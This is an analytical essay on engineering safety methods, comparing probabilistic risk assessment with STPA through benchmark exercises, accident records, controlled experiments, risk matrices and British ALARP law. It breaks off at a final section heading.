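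The report says that all the teams found the most important hazards. This means only that the teams agreed with one another, because nobody had an independent list to check their findings against. Lauridsen and colleagues add that applying the statement to accident prevention would be misleading, because the teams' techniques differed greatly in how well they found hazards and ways of preventing them.

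The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. For a ruptured pressurised tank, their estimates of the distance at which ammonia would kill 1% of the people exposed ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. Analysts can at least test this half of the calculation by experiment. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* reports that 21 groups modelled ammonia releases from earlier field trials between 2021 and 2024. At any distance, the predictions ranged up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements, although most models still met the usual criteria for acceptable agreement.

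### Three claims for risk numbers

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, used benchmarks like ASSURANCE to judge three claims for PRA. They concluded that the most ambitious claim, that PRA estimates total risk accurately enough to support correct decisions, is false. They found that nobody had tested the weaker claim that PRA improves safety more than similar methods without numbers. They thought the third claim, that PRA is of some use, was plausible but a poor defence of such an expensive method.

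They argue that a method can't be accurate if different people get very different answers from it. This doesn't show that every PRA is wrong, since one of the ASSURANCE teams may have been right about the pipe. But a company that commissions a single PRA doesn't know whether its estimate is an accurate one. Uncertainty ranges may not help much. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team's stated range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

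Rae and colleagues write that the benchmarks showed differences of up to six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million, and that differences of more than three orders were common. The frequencies in the final ASSURANCE report support the claim about three orders better than the claim about six. Four of the 11 first-round spreads exceeded a factor of 1,000, but the largest was about 25,000, just over four orders.

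The ASSURANCE paper that they cite, by Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), appeared before the organisers had compared the teams' numbers, so the figure of six orders of magnitude, if it is right, probably comes from one of the other two exercises they cite. In one, from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams produced what Markert and colleagues call "very large differences". *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) appears to describe the other. In that exercise, regulators and researchers from central and eastern Europe reviewed an existing analysis of a chemical plant instead of writing their own, and still disagreed roughly as much as the teams in earlier exercises. They paid little attention to how quickly operators would respond to a leak, although this assumption affected the result more than others they debated at length. Even a factor of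 1,000 is too large for most decisions, so the argument against accuracy does not depend on the figure of six orders.

Rae and colleagues do not recommend replacing PRA with a qualitative method. They think many of its flaws are just as common in risk assessment without numbers, and that PRA, done well, probably helps people design safer systems. They compiled a list of flaws to help reviewers tell good analyses from bad. The list includes ignoring software, ignoring organisational failures and assuming that a system's required behaviour is safe, all of which Leveson also criticises.

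They also found very little research that tests PRA. That is changing slowly. Van Oudenaren, Grupa and colleagues (2024) reported interim results from a comparison of reactor accident calculations by six institutions, the first large international benchmark of its kind in 30 years.

### Estimates against outcomes

The space shuttle flew often enough to allow a rough comparison of risk estimates with actual losses. NASA lost two shuttles and their crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. According to collectSPACE, a space history website, managers at the start of the programme put the chance of a loss at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it closer to 1 in 100. The New York Times reported that a NASA consultant estimated 1 in 145 in 1995, nine years after the Challenger accident.

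| Estimated chance of a loss per flight | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 145 (consultant, 1995) | 24% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 39% |

The record refutes the managers' figure. But if the story about Apollo is true, NASA had already given up such calculations, so the managers' error is poor evidence against PRA. The record is consistent with the other two estimates, but two losses are too few to measure the rate well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

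The risk also changed over time. NASA's safety office later calculated that the chance of a catastrophic accident had been 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with the loss of Challenger. If so, even the engineers' figure was about ten times too low for the early flights. The early record doesn't show which figure is more accurate, because a first loss on exactly the 25th flight has a probability of about 0.8% on the engineers' figure and 0.7% on the later one. The later analysis also drew on 30 years of flights, so it doesn't show what a PRA would have predicted in 1981. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a NASA study, adds that the risk tended to change in steps and could rise, for instance when NASA gave up safety margin for better performance.

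Benjamin and colleagues counted three core-melt accidents at nuclear power plants up to 2012, about four times as many as the Reactor Safety Study's rate implied. If that rate were correct, the chance of three or more would be about 4%, so it was probably too low for the world's reactors as a whole.

The size of the underestimate depends on which accidents and reactors one counts. The study analysed American plants, but only one of the three accidents, Three Mile Island, happened in the United States. Chernobyl's reactor had a very different Soviet design. At Fukushima, three reactors melted down after one tsunami, so counting reactors instead of accidents raises the total from three to five. Even so, an error by a factor of four to seven is small compared with many of the differences between the ASSURANCE teams' results.

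For a single plant, no such check is possible. Suppose a PRA predicts one accident in a million years. Rae and colleagues point out that 40 years without that accident would be negligible evidence for the prediction. The probability of 40 quiet years is:

0.999999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.99996 if the PRA is right

0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96 if accidents are really 1,000 times as frequent

Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would be only 51% sure of the lower one after 40 years without an accident. An accident would be much more informative, because it is nearly 1,000 times as likely at the higher rate. A plant's own history can therefore hardly ever confirm that an estimate is good, although it can expose a bad one. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, call it virtually impossible to validate such estimates by experiment. Like Leveson, they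 note that many major accidents followed scenarios that people had dismissed as improbable.

### How much error a decision can bear

An estimate must be more accurate the closer it is to the point where the decision would change. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that is allowed at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours. If analysts estimate 0.8, the error must be below 0.2 faults per million hours for the estimate to show that the system meets the limit. The benchmarks provide no evidence that analysts can be this precise about rare accidents.

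A rough estimate can be enough when the margin is wide. The Dutch criterion for risk to groups allowed an accident expected once in 100,000 years to affect at most ten people. The ASSURANCE organisers had deliberately invented a dense population around the plant, and the teams' figures for that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000 people, so every team found the plant over the limit.

The Dutch criterion for individuals was harder to apply. It required that nobody near a new plant face a yearly risk of death above one in a million. Five teams' estimates of the average distance at which the risk falls to that level could be compared, and they ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. Under two teams' estimates, a planner would have had to refuse permission for a house 1,200 metres away, but under the other three the planner could have granted it.

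This is strong evidence against using a PRA to show that a plant narrowly meets a strict limit. It also counts against comparing the totals for two plants analysed by different teams, because the difference may come from the teams.

Ranking scenarios, the use that Apostolakis defends, has proved more repeatable. The ASSURANCE teams mostly agreed on which scenarios ranked highest and lowest. In the exercise that Fabbri and colleagues describe, the same two scenarios dominated both the original analysis and the reviewers' average, although the reviewers gave some weight to three others that the original analysis had treated as negligible.

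In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, Miller (2018), a safety consultant who gave up PRA after ten years, argues that data on large leaks are too sparse to rank types of equipment by how often they leak. The uncertainty in a single leak frequency can span a factor of 1,000 or more, while the frequencies for different types usually differ by less than a factor of 100. In some installations, designers have replaced flanges with welded joints to lower the calculated risk. Miller thinks this is a mistake, because flanges make equipment easier to isolate, inspect and maintain.

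Miller also objects to using risk estimates to compare design options. If one option has a risk of 5 ± 1 and another 4 ± 1, the difference could be anything from −1 to 3, so even their order is uncertain. This is true when the errors are independent, but a shared error, such as a generic leak rate that is ten times too high, would not change the order. It would make the calculated benefit ten times too large. Comparing two versions of a plant with one model is therefore more reliable than comparing two plants with two models, but it may still not show whether the better version is worth its cost.

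The evidence counts least against using PRA to learn about a plant. Rae and colleagues suggest that several analyses by people with different backgrounds might be a cost-effective way to learn about safety, even if the totals vary wildly. In ASSURANCE, some teams assumed that the refrigerated tank would release all its contents at once if it ruptured, while others expected the concrete wall around it to hold the liquid. The plant's engineers could investigate which assumption was right.

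## What the evidence shows about STPA as the alternative

STPA produces no probabilities, so it can't be faulted for inaccurate ones, but its users can still miss hazards, disagree with one another and fail to prevent accidents. Critics look for the same faults in PRA. Rae and colleagues, who rejected the strongest claims for PRA, declined to endorse qualitative methods in its place. Most of the evidence on STPA concerns whether its users find real hazards that other analysts overlook.

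### A helicopter and a naval vessel

In the Black Hawk comparison, Leveson's group found realistic scenarios for every failure the official assessment had called improbable. One of her examples involves the equipment that keeps ice off the rotor blades. If a main generator stops in icing conditions, the crew has to switch on a spare driven by the auxiliary power unit. The official assessment considered damage to that unit. The STPA team also asked why a crew might leave a working unit switched off, which drew attention to the equipment that warns the crew.

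The baseline assessment came from a real defence project, but it used a risk matrix, which is a much weaker method than a PRA. Leveson's group also already knew how Black Hawks had been lost, including in the 1994 shooting-down, long before the analysis, so including a loss of communication was not a prediction.

In the other military case, Leveson's group applied STPA to the heavily software-dependent positioning system of a new naval vessel. The vessel's owners relied on the official risk assessment, ignored the STPA and put the vessel into service. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the accident "sounds like" a scenario the STPA had identified.

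In this case the analysis came before the accident, so hindsight can't explain the match. The match is weaker evidence if the analysts listed many scenarios, since a list of 300 is much more likely to include the next accident than a list of five. "Sounds like" is also Leveson's own judgement, not an investigator's finding.

### A pump that switched itself off

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran a better-controlled test, which its engineers described at a public hearing recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). They based the test on a real event at a nuclear plant, where an emergency cooling pump driven by a steam turbine shut itself down whenever operators tried to start it.

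The steam valve was closed but leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute. The control room had no display of the turbine's speed. When the operators ordered a start, the steam valve began to open, but the software did not register the order until the valve was 17% open. Until then, it treated any speed above 1,000 revolutions per minute as the result of a leak and closed a second valve to protect the turbine. Because the turbine was already turning at 700, it could pass 1,000 before the steam valve was 17% open, which a turbine starting from rest could not do. The software therefore stopped the pump that the operators were trying to start.

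EPRI gave two MIT researchers, one of them John Thomas, a diagram of the system without telling them about the event. About three days later they returned a list of ways the system could misbehave, including the delayed signal from the steam valve.

This is the best single result in STPA's favour, because the event was real and the analysts did not know about it. But EPRI's engineers told them to stop once the cause had turned up, so the exercise did not show how many of the other items on the list were real problems. EPRI's worked example also covered only one control action, the command to open the second valve further. The analysts described its context with five variables: the state of the plant (two possibilities), the valve's position (three), the turbine's speed (three), the water flow (three) and the start signal (two). That gives:

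2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations

Someone then has to judge each combination once for every way the command could be unsafe. Thomas said logical shortcuts reduce this table to about seven rows.

John Stetkar, a member of the NRC's advisory panel, called STPA "nothing more than a truth table" and warned that people lose interest long before they finish a large one. He added that designers of diesel generators had bypassed such protective shutdowns 50 years earlier, so an engineer with that experience might have spotted the flaw without STPA. Thomas replied that the table is only half the method, and that an analyst drawing a fault tree gets much less guidance on what to put in it.

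The test was less rigorous for the older methods. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* call the test a "blind study to test multiple methods". At the hearing, however, EPRI's Bruce Geddes asserted that neither fault trees nor failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would have revealed the cause. In FMEA, analysts consider how each component could fail and trace the effects. Geddes did not describe giving the same diagram to specialists in those methods who were also unaware of the event.

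A second case suggests that methods other than STPA can also improve on FMEA. A technician at another plant had dropped a screw into a control cabinet, shorting out a circuit board and stopping some of the cooling-water pumps. Engineers with 30 years' experience had left that board out of their FMEA. The EPRI team found it with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply a list of guide words to each part of the design to find possible deviations. A fault tree had already shown that losing two of the cabinet's communication modules could shut down the plant. However, the team knew about the accident when it turned to HAZOP, so this was not a blind test. EPRI concluded that no single method was enough and recommended combining several.

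### Redoing a printed example

Leveson's group has also compared STPA with ARP 4761, the aviation guideline on safety assessment, using the guideline's own worked example, an aircraft wheel brake system. The group reported hazards involving software, human factors and operations that the guideline's process had omitted.

Squair objected that the worked example represented the guideline poorly, and that other researchers had pointed out problems with it in 1999, but he agreed that the guideline focuses too much on failures. The comparison shows what an engineer could miss by copying the example, but an experienced team at an aircraft manufacturer might have done better.

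Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University, replying to Squair, had no doubt that the traditional methods miss real hazards. He cited a software error they had not found, which made a Boeing 777 pitch without any command from its pilots after it left Perth in 2005. But he was wary of drawing general conclusions from one reworked example. Others dismiss such exercises altogether because, they say, any doctoral student can improve a method enough to do better on a particular case. Ladkin thought that went too far, because many papers with the same result make it very likely that the traditional methods miss things.

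According to Ladkin, in 2010 Daniel Jackson used Alloy, a formal modelling language, to find problems that STPA had missed in an example from Leveson's book. Jan Sanders, from Ladkin's group, then found more that Jackson seemed to have missed. Later analysts have an advantage in such comparisons because they can start from the earlier findings.

### Twenty-one students

An experiment can remove that advantage by giving the same systems to people using different methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to a different system each, after two hours of training in each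 method. The students wrote safety requirements for the software, with no past accident to discover, and did not know the researchers' hypotheses.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, but in effect it compares the lengths of the students' lists. They divided the number of requirements found with each method by the total from all three methods, and did not compare the requirements with a list of correct ones. If two groups had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total, the shares would add up to more than 100%. The shares add up to exactly 100%, so either the methods never overlapped, which is hard to believe,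 or the total includes duplicates.

The STPA lists were about 36% longer than the FMEA lists and took 23% more time to produce, so STPA yielded about 10% more entries per minute. The second column is a better measure of breadth, but the researchers based their types partly on Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

Equal training makes this a fair comparison between beginners. It says little about specialists, and each method's averages rest on only three group reports.

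### A comparison with a mature PRA

*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) used a much more demanding baseline. Koivisto, a consultant, applied STPA to the backup cooling of a spent fuel pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, whose operator funded the work. Engineers there have been updating their PRA since the 1980s. For this system, the PRA drew on an FMEA with 40 component failure modes and a human reliability analysis with four operator errors.

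STPA identified all of them and described the operators' errors in more detail. The PRA had a single probability for operators failing to recognise that they needed the system or failing to operate it. Koivisto's scenarios included reasons for the errors, such as wrong instructions that led an operator to connect the pump to an empty tank. Nuclear industry experts thought the control diagram was the most useful part because it combined information from many documents.

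Koivisto nevertheless concluded that the benefits for the PRA did not justify the extra time. STPA produced many scenarios with no way to rank them, and FMEA was probably more efficient for single component failures. The system was simple and mostly operated by hand, so STPA might have been more useful on a complex one. Koivisto describes no precautions to keep knowledge of the PRA from influencing the STPA, so the complete overlap is weaker evidence than the blind result at EPRI.

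STPA did best when compared with a risk matrix and a flawed printed example, and it added the least to a PRA that engineers had maintained for decades. Results from one simple cooling system are not enough to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to distrust large claims based on comparisons with weak baselines.

The extra time also conflicts with a claim by Leveson and Thomas that STPA turned out to be much less costly than traditional methods. Both may be true of different systems, because a small cooling system doesn't offer the saving that Ray Torok of EPRI described. He said that a full FMEA might run to 1,000 pages, and that starting from the losses that matter might cut it to 100.

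### Outages at Google

Google is a better place to test whether STPA prevents failures, because software outages are far more common than reactor accidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports a pilot study that Google published in 2021. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. The analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if they had done it before the system was built.

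That is Google's own estimate, and no second team tried another method on the same system. The four incidents had already happened, and recognising the cause of a known outage is easier than predicting an unknown one.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 case in which a program that reduces unused computing quotas received far too low a figure for a critical service's resource use. The program calculated a smaller quota and held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning. The reduction then took effect and caused a major outage. STPA suits this kind of fault because the analyst has to examine the feedback each controller receives, and Google's engineers had understood that feedback less well than the commands.

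Falzone and Sloss add that later analyses, each taking engineer-weeks, found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage. Falzone and Sloss don't estimate how many would have caused one. They also write that failures had become rarer over 25 years, mostly before Google used STPA, so a further drop in failures would not by itself show that STPA caused it.

A trial could show whether STPA reduces outages. Google could apply STPA to 200 services and leave 200 similar ones alone. If each service normally has a major outage once every five years, and STPA halves that rate, Google would expect about 20 outages in the first group and 40 in the second within a year. If STPA had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The same trial would not be feasible for nuclear reactors, because core melts are thousands of times rarer.

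### Whether two teams would agree

The ASSURANCE project had seven teams analyze the same ammonia plant, which revealed the spread in their PRA results. None of the comparisons above tested STPA this way. Even in the Stuttgart experiment, only one group applied STPA to each system, so the results cannot show whether a second group would have found the same requirements.

STPA results may differ from one analyst to another. Koivisto found that the number of scenarios depends heavily on how readily the analyst merges similar causes, so totals such as Google's "hundreds" are hard to compare. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that choosing the right level of detail for a control diagram was a major challenge to teach in a two-day workshop. Most attendees of a later three-day workshop did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

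Much of the favourable evidence therefore shows what experts can do with STPA. Thomas, one of EPRI's two analysts, helped to write the STPA handbook and was lead author of *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021), a study of the method for the regulator. His success with the pump does not show what a newly trained engineer would find.

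### What a complete analysis would mean

Leveson concedes that "one cannot ensure completeness in any non-mathematical process". She claims only that a rigorous procedure reduces shortcuts and biases and leads people to consider more possible causes. Thomas went further at the hearing, claiming that, under control theory, STPA's categories cover every type of unsafe control action.

The two statements are compatible, because analysts can have a complete set of categories and still not fill them completely. The 108 combinations for the pump cover every state of the five chosen variables. If the analysts had overlooked a sixth variable with two possible states, their table would have contained only half of the 216 possible combinations. Limited time can also leave an analysis incomplete. In *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a team that spent about 50 hours on an STPA of a staff training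 programme called its results accurate but "not exhaustive".

Two independent teams could at least estimate what they had missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, a second finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 50 are half of the total:

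total hazards ≈ (40 × 50) / 20 = 100

Together the teams found 70, so about 30 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, as two teams trained in the same method and working from the same documents probably would.

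## How to set priorities and accept risk without probabilities

An STPA can produce hundreds of scenarios, as it did at Google, and few projects can deal with all of them at once. Ranking the scenarios by severity leaves many ties. For an airliner, for example, most of the serious scenarios end in a crash. Engineers usually break the ties by likelihood, a measure Leveson wants to replace.

### The risk matrix

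The usual tool for combining severity with likelihood is a risk matrix. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E has this one:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

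*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes how an earlier edition's matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. An assessor would arguably give both the top frequency rating but call the small spill negligible and the large one marginal or critical. The large spill would then get the higher risk rating, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

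Leveson has other objections to the matrix besides people's poor judgement of likelihood. The categories are vague enough for two assessors to rate the same event differently, and moving the boundaries between categories can change the ranking. Assessors who rate failures one at a time, as they did for the Black Hawk, overlook combinations of failures, such as a crew losing its altitude, heading and airspeed readings together in poor visibility. She also thinks rare catastrophes get too little attention. In the matrix above, an improbable catastrophe has the same rating as a frequent but negligible event.

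She also cites the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, whose *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. When more severe events tend to be rarer, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example of a four-cell risk matrix. The matrix rates a hazard as high risk if its frequency and severity are both high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. The true risk is frequency times severity. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" means above 0.5, and every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75.

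| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every hazard of this kind rated medium has a true risk below 0.125, and every one rated low has a true risk of 0.125 or more. Someone using the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

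Negative correlation is probably common, because safety work has made the most serious events rarer. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in ratings of 12 infections that donated blood can carry, using Canadian data in which frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The ratings correctly put the medium risks above the low ones, but the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They found a reversal only after adding hypothetical hazards to fill a gap in the data. They advise using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

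Cox's result gives Leveson only limited support, because a ranking can be backwards only if there is a correct order, which Cox calculates by multiplying frequency by severity. Krisper draws the opposite lesson from the same work, arguing that analysts should abandon the categories and estimate actual frequencies and losses, with ranges to show their uncertainty.

### Rating the controls

Leveson would keep the matrix but change what assessors rate. They would rate hazards instead of individual failures, and take each hazard's severity from the ranked losses. In place of likelihood, they would use the strength of the potential controls. She suggests four ranks, from strongest to weakest:

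1. Designers can eliminate the cause.
2. Designers can reduce or control how often it occurs.
3. The system or its operators can detect it and limit the harm.
4. Only training and procedures are available.

One of her examples comes from the Black Hawk helicopter. The torque of the main rotor tends to turn the body the opposite way, and the crew counters this with pedals that control the tail rotor. If the crew members don't press the pedals far enough, they can lose control and hit an obstacle or the ground. In one scenario, they don't know that they haven't pressed far enough. Leveson lists five possible reasons and suggests controls for them, but doesn't rank them. The ranks below are one plausible reading.

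| Why the crew doesn't know | Possible control | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The instruments malfunction in poor visibility | Redundant, fault-tolerant instruments | 2 |
| The instruments work but show too little for poor visibility | A better display | 2 |
| The crew misunderstands how the aircraft will respond | A better display, and training | 2 and 4 |
| The crew is confused about which automatic mode is active | Redesigned automation and feedback | 2 |
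| The controls give wrong or insufficient feedback | Redesigned feedback | 2 |

This is useful for finding what to fix. The official assessment relied on redundancy, which addresses only the first row. But the ranks hardly differ among the five causes. Leveson accepts that four ranks may be too simple and suggests also estimating how thoroughly each control would work, which is close to estimating a probability.

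Early in a project, assessors are also rating controls that nobody has built yet. If a team rates a hazard low because a strong control is available, then spends its money elsewhere, the control will not exist. The low rating therefore makes sense only if the team has committed to building the control.

### Hundreds of spacecraft designs

Leveson's group used a more elaborate version of this idea for NASA, which wanted to compare designs for crewed missions to the Moon and Mars. Records of past missions were little help because every design involved new technology. The group replaced likelihood with mitigability, meaning how easily and how well designers could deal with a hazard.

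Experts listed the hazards in each phase of a mission and rated the worst loss each hazard could cause to people, the mission and equipment. They then rated countermeasures by cost and difficulty (low, medium or high) and by effectiveness (1 to 4). For an overheating nuclear reactor on a planet's surface, one countermeasure was to avoid nuclear power. It had a medium cost and a high effectiveness rating, because it would remove the hazard. A backup power supply had a high cost and the lowest effectiveness rating, because it could only limit the damage.

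The group scored each design with a weighted average of severity and mitigability, and automated the calculation because there were hundreds of designs. A design scored better if it sent heavy modules to Mars ahead of the crew, since engineers could test them there first, or if it required fewer dockings. The engineers used the scores to choose a smaller set of designs to study in detail. Errors in a rough score matter less for this purpose, because a good design only has to make the shortlist.

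### What the scores leave out

Weighted scores share one of the matrix's defects. As Krisper points out, the numbers on an ordinal scale show only an order, so adding or multiplying them has no defined meaning. An effectiveness of 4 is better than 2 but not necessarily twice as good. Suppose two designs each have two equally important hazards. Replacing the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 2, 4 and 8 keeps the order of the ratings but changes which design wins:

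| | Effectiveness of countermeasures | Average using 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average using 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | Best for one hazard, worst for the other | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Design B | Second best for both | 3 | 4 |

Simple scores can still beat intuition if someone checks their predictions against reality, according to Eight to Late's blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). NASA could not check its scores for hundreds of spacecraft designs this way, because most of them would never fly. Engineers who cannot check their scores can at least vary the numbers and weights to see whether the same designs stay near the top of the ranking.

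A more basic problem is that the strength of a control is only part of likelihood:

accident frequency = frequency of the cause × share of cases the control misses

Suppose one cause arises on one flight in 100, and a design change (rank 2) stops 90% of the resulting accidents. Another arises on one flight in a million, and training (rank 4) stops half. The first still leads to an accident once in 1,000 flights and the second once in 2 million, but Leveson's ranks make the second look more likely. She would object that nobody knows these frequencies, but engineers often know that one condition is routine and another is extraordinary, and the ranks don't reflect that knowledge.

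Some users of STPA have reintroduced likelihood into their rankings. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, ranked unsafe control actions by severity, the controller's place in the hierarchy and a score from experts. Likelihood of occurrence was one of the five factors in the experts' score.

Cox (2009) shows in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that working down even a correctly ranked priority list may not be the best use of a budget when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated. For example, two sensor upgrades might top the list even though one software flaw could make both useless. An owner who can afford two measures might do better to buy one of the upgrades and an unrelated measure from further down the list. This applies to lists from a PRA as much as to Leveson's.

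Leveson acknowledges that her method assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely. She considers this better than assuming that old hardware failure rates will apply to a new system, while either ignoring all other causes or making up probabilities for them. Her argument is good against that practice, because an engineer who asks how to control a confusing display is at least considering it as a possible cause. It is weaker against an analyst who gives a range for each cause and explains the evidence behind it. She also offers no test of whether her ranks put hazards in a better order.

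Nor do the ranks tell a team when to stop. After improving the Black Hawk's instruments, its designers could always add another warning.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 1949 Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" means weighing the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. A company may leave out a safety measure only if that sacrifice is greatly out of proportion to the risk.

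Many companies make this comparison with a PRA and a cost-benefit analysis. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, argues that they have misunderstood the law, which does not require them to quantify risk. From 1992 until 2005, regulations did require this of offshore platform operators, who had to show that an accident would make the crew's temporary refuge unusable less than once in 1,000 years. Miller has since obtained approval for offshore and onshore safety cases that contained no calculated risks.

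Those approvals are good evidence that the regulator does not insist on numbers. Miller's further claim that courts would reject a PRA is less well supported, because it relies on the Royal Statistical Society's guidance on evidence, and he acknowledges that there is very little precedent for major accidents.

Miller wants companies to write what he calls a well-reasoned argument. The company identifies the foreseeable hazards and their consequences, removes the hazards it can, and shows that the remaining safeguards are independent and work in each relevant scenario. It follows good practice and adopts every other available measure unless it can explain why the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

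Miller's best example, in *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer* (2022), concerns fire-fighting systems on some offshore gas platforms. PRA models generally assumed that such systems halved the risk from fire. Miller recounts that his analysis showed they were ineffective and could produce lethal steam. Maintaining the systems also exposed technicians to extra danger, because they had to fly out by helicopter. The regulator somewhat reluctantly accepted the argument. Nobody needed to know how often fires occur, because the systems did more harm than good in a fire. If the systems had saved some lives, the company would have had to weigh those lives against deaths in helicopter crashes, and the answer would have depended on how often fires occur.

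The 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people, shows what can go wrong with the numerical approach. The rail industry had rejected an automatic system that should have prevented the crash, partly because an analysis put its cost at 3.1 times its benefit. The public inquiry considered the analysis sound. Miller replies that a ratio of 3.1 may not be gross disproportion, and that it is trivial compared with the errors in such calculations, given how far the ASSURANCE teams disagreed. He is right that such a narrow result could not by itself justify rejecting the system, although one crash does not prove that the estimate was wrong.

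### Likelihood under another name

Miller's method still uses likelihood to decide which accidents are "foreseeable". Official guidance counts a helicopter hitting an offshore platform as foreseeable, but not an airliner hitting one, although both are possible. Miller would also let a company dismiss an accident that requires a large pipe to rupture, the wind to blow in an unlikely direction and the shutdown system to fail, if the three events are independent. This amounts to multiplying small probabilities without putting numbers on them, and it fails in the same way as the numerical calculation if the events share a cause.

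Miller applies this test to Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, where cold, brittle metal fractured in 1998 and the explosion killed two people. A more expensive material (rank 1 on Leveson's scale) would have prevented the fracture, whereas operating procedures (rank 4) were cheaper but fallible. He would accept the procedures only if a detailed review or an STPA showed enough independent safeguards to make the dangerous mistakes virtually unforeseeable, which still requires someone to judge how unlikely those mistakes are.

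The judgement can often be very rough. Suppose a measure costs £1 million and might prevent an accident that would kill ten people. At £2.45 million per life, the value that Miller reports from the Ladbroke Grove analysis, those deaths count as £24.5 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the company may refuse the measure only if:

£1 million > 10 × r × £24.5 million

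Here *r* is the amount by which the measure reduces the probability of the accident over the plant's life. The company may refuse if *r* is below about 0.4%, so it needs to know only whether *r* is above or below that figure. For a £1,000 repair, such as rewiring a misleading indicator, the threshold is about 1 in 245,000, and few people would argue that fixing a known flaw reduces the probability by less than that. For a £100 million measure it is about 41%, which hardly any safeguard against a rare accident could reach. Leveson and Miller can therefore do without a probability estimate when a measure is very cheap or very expensive, but not so easily when its price is in between.

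### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

A company can take every reasonably practicable measure and still leave people in serious danger. Suppose a plant's neighbour faces a 1 in 2,000 risk of death each year, and the only remaining measure would cost £1 billion. That cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the company has already done everything reasonably practicable. But the risk is five times the Health and Safety Executive's limit for members of the public, which is 1 in 10,000 a year.

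Miller found no such limit in the legislation and treats the regulator's figures as non-binding guidance. Krisper would instead have analysts calculate the range of possible losses and compare it with the risk the organisation is willing to accept. Paté-Cornell also argues for using numbers. Krisper and Paté-Cornell are right that applying a numerical limit requires a numerical estimate. Neither Leveson's ranks nor Miller's argument can show whether the neighbour's risk is above or below 1 in 10,000.

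A calculation may not show whether a risk is acceptable either. Miller compared the ASSURANCE results with the regulator's risk bands and found that estimates for one accident at the ammonia plant ranged from intolerable to broadly acceptable. With estimates that far apart, a regulator would have to ask for better evidence or a safer design.

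## Methods that combine STPA with quantitative risk estimation

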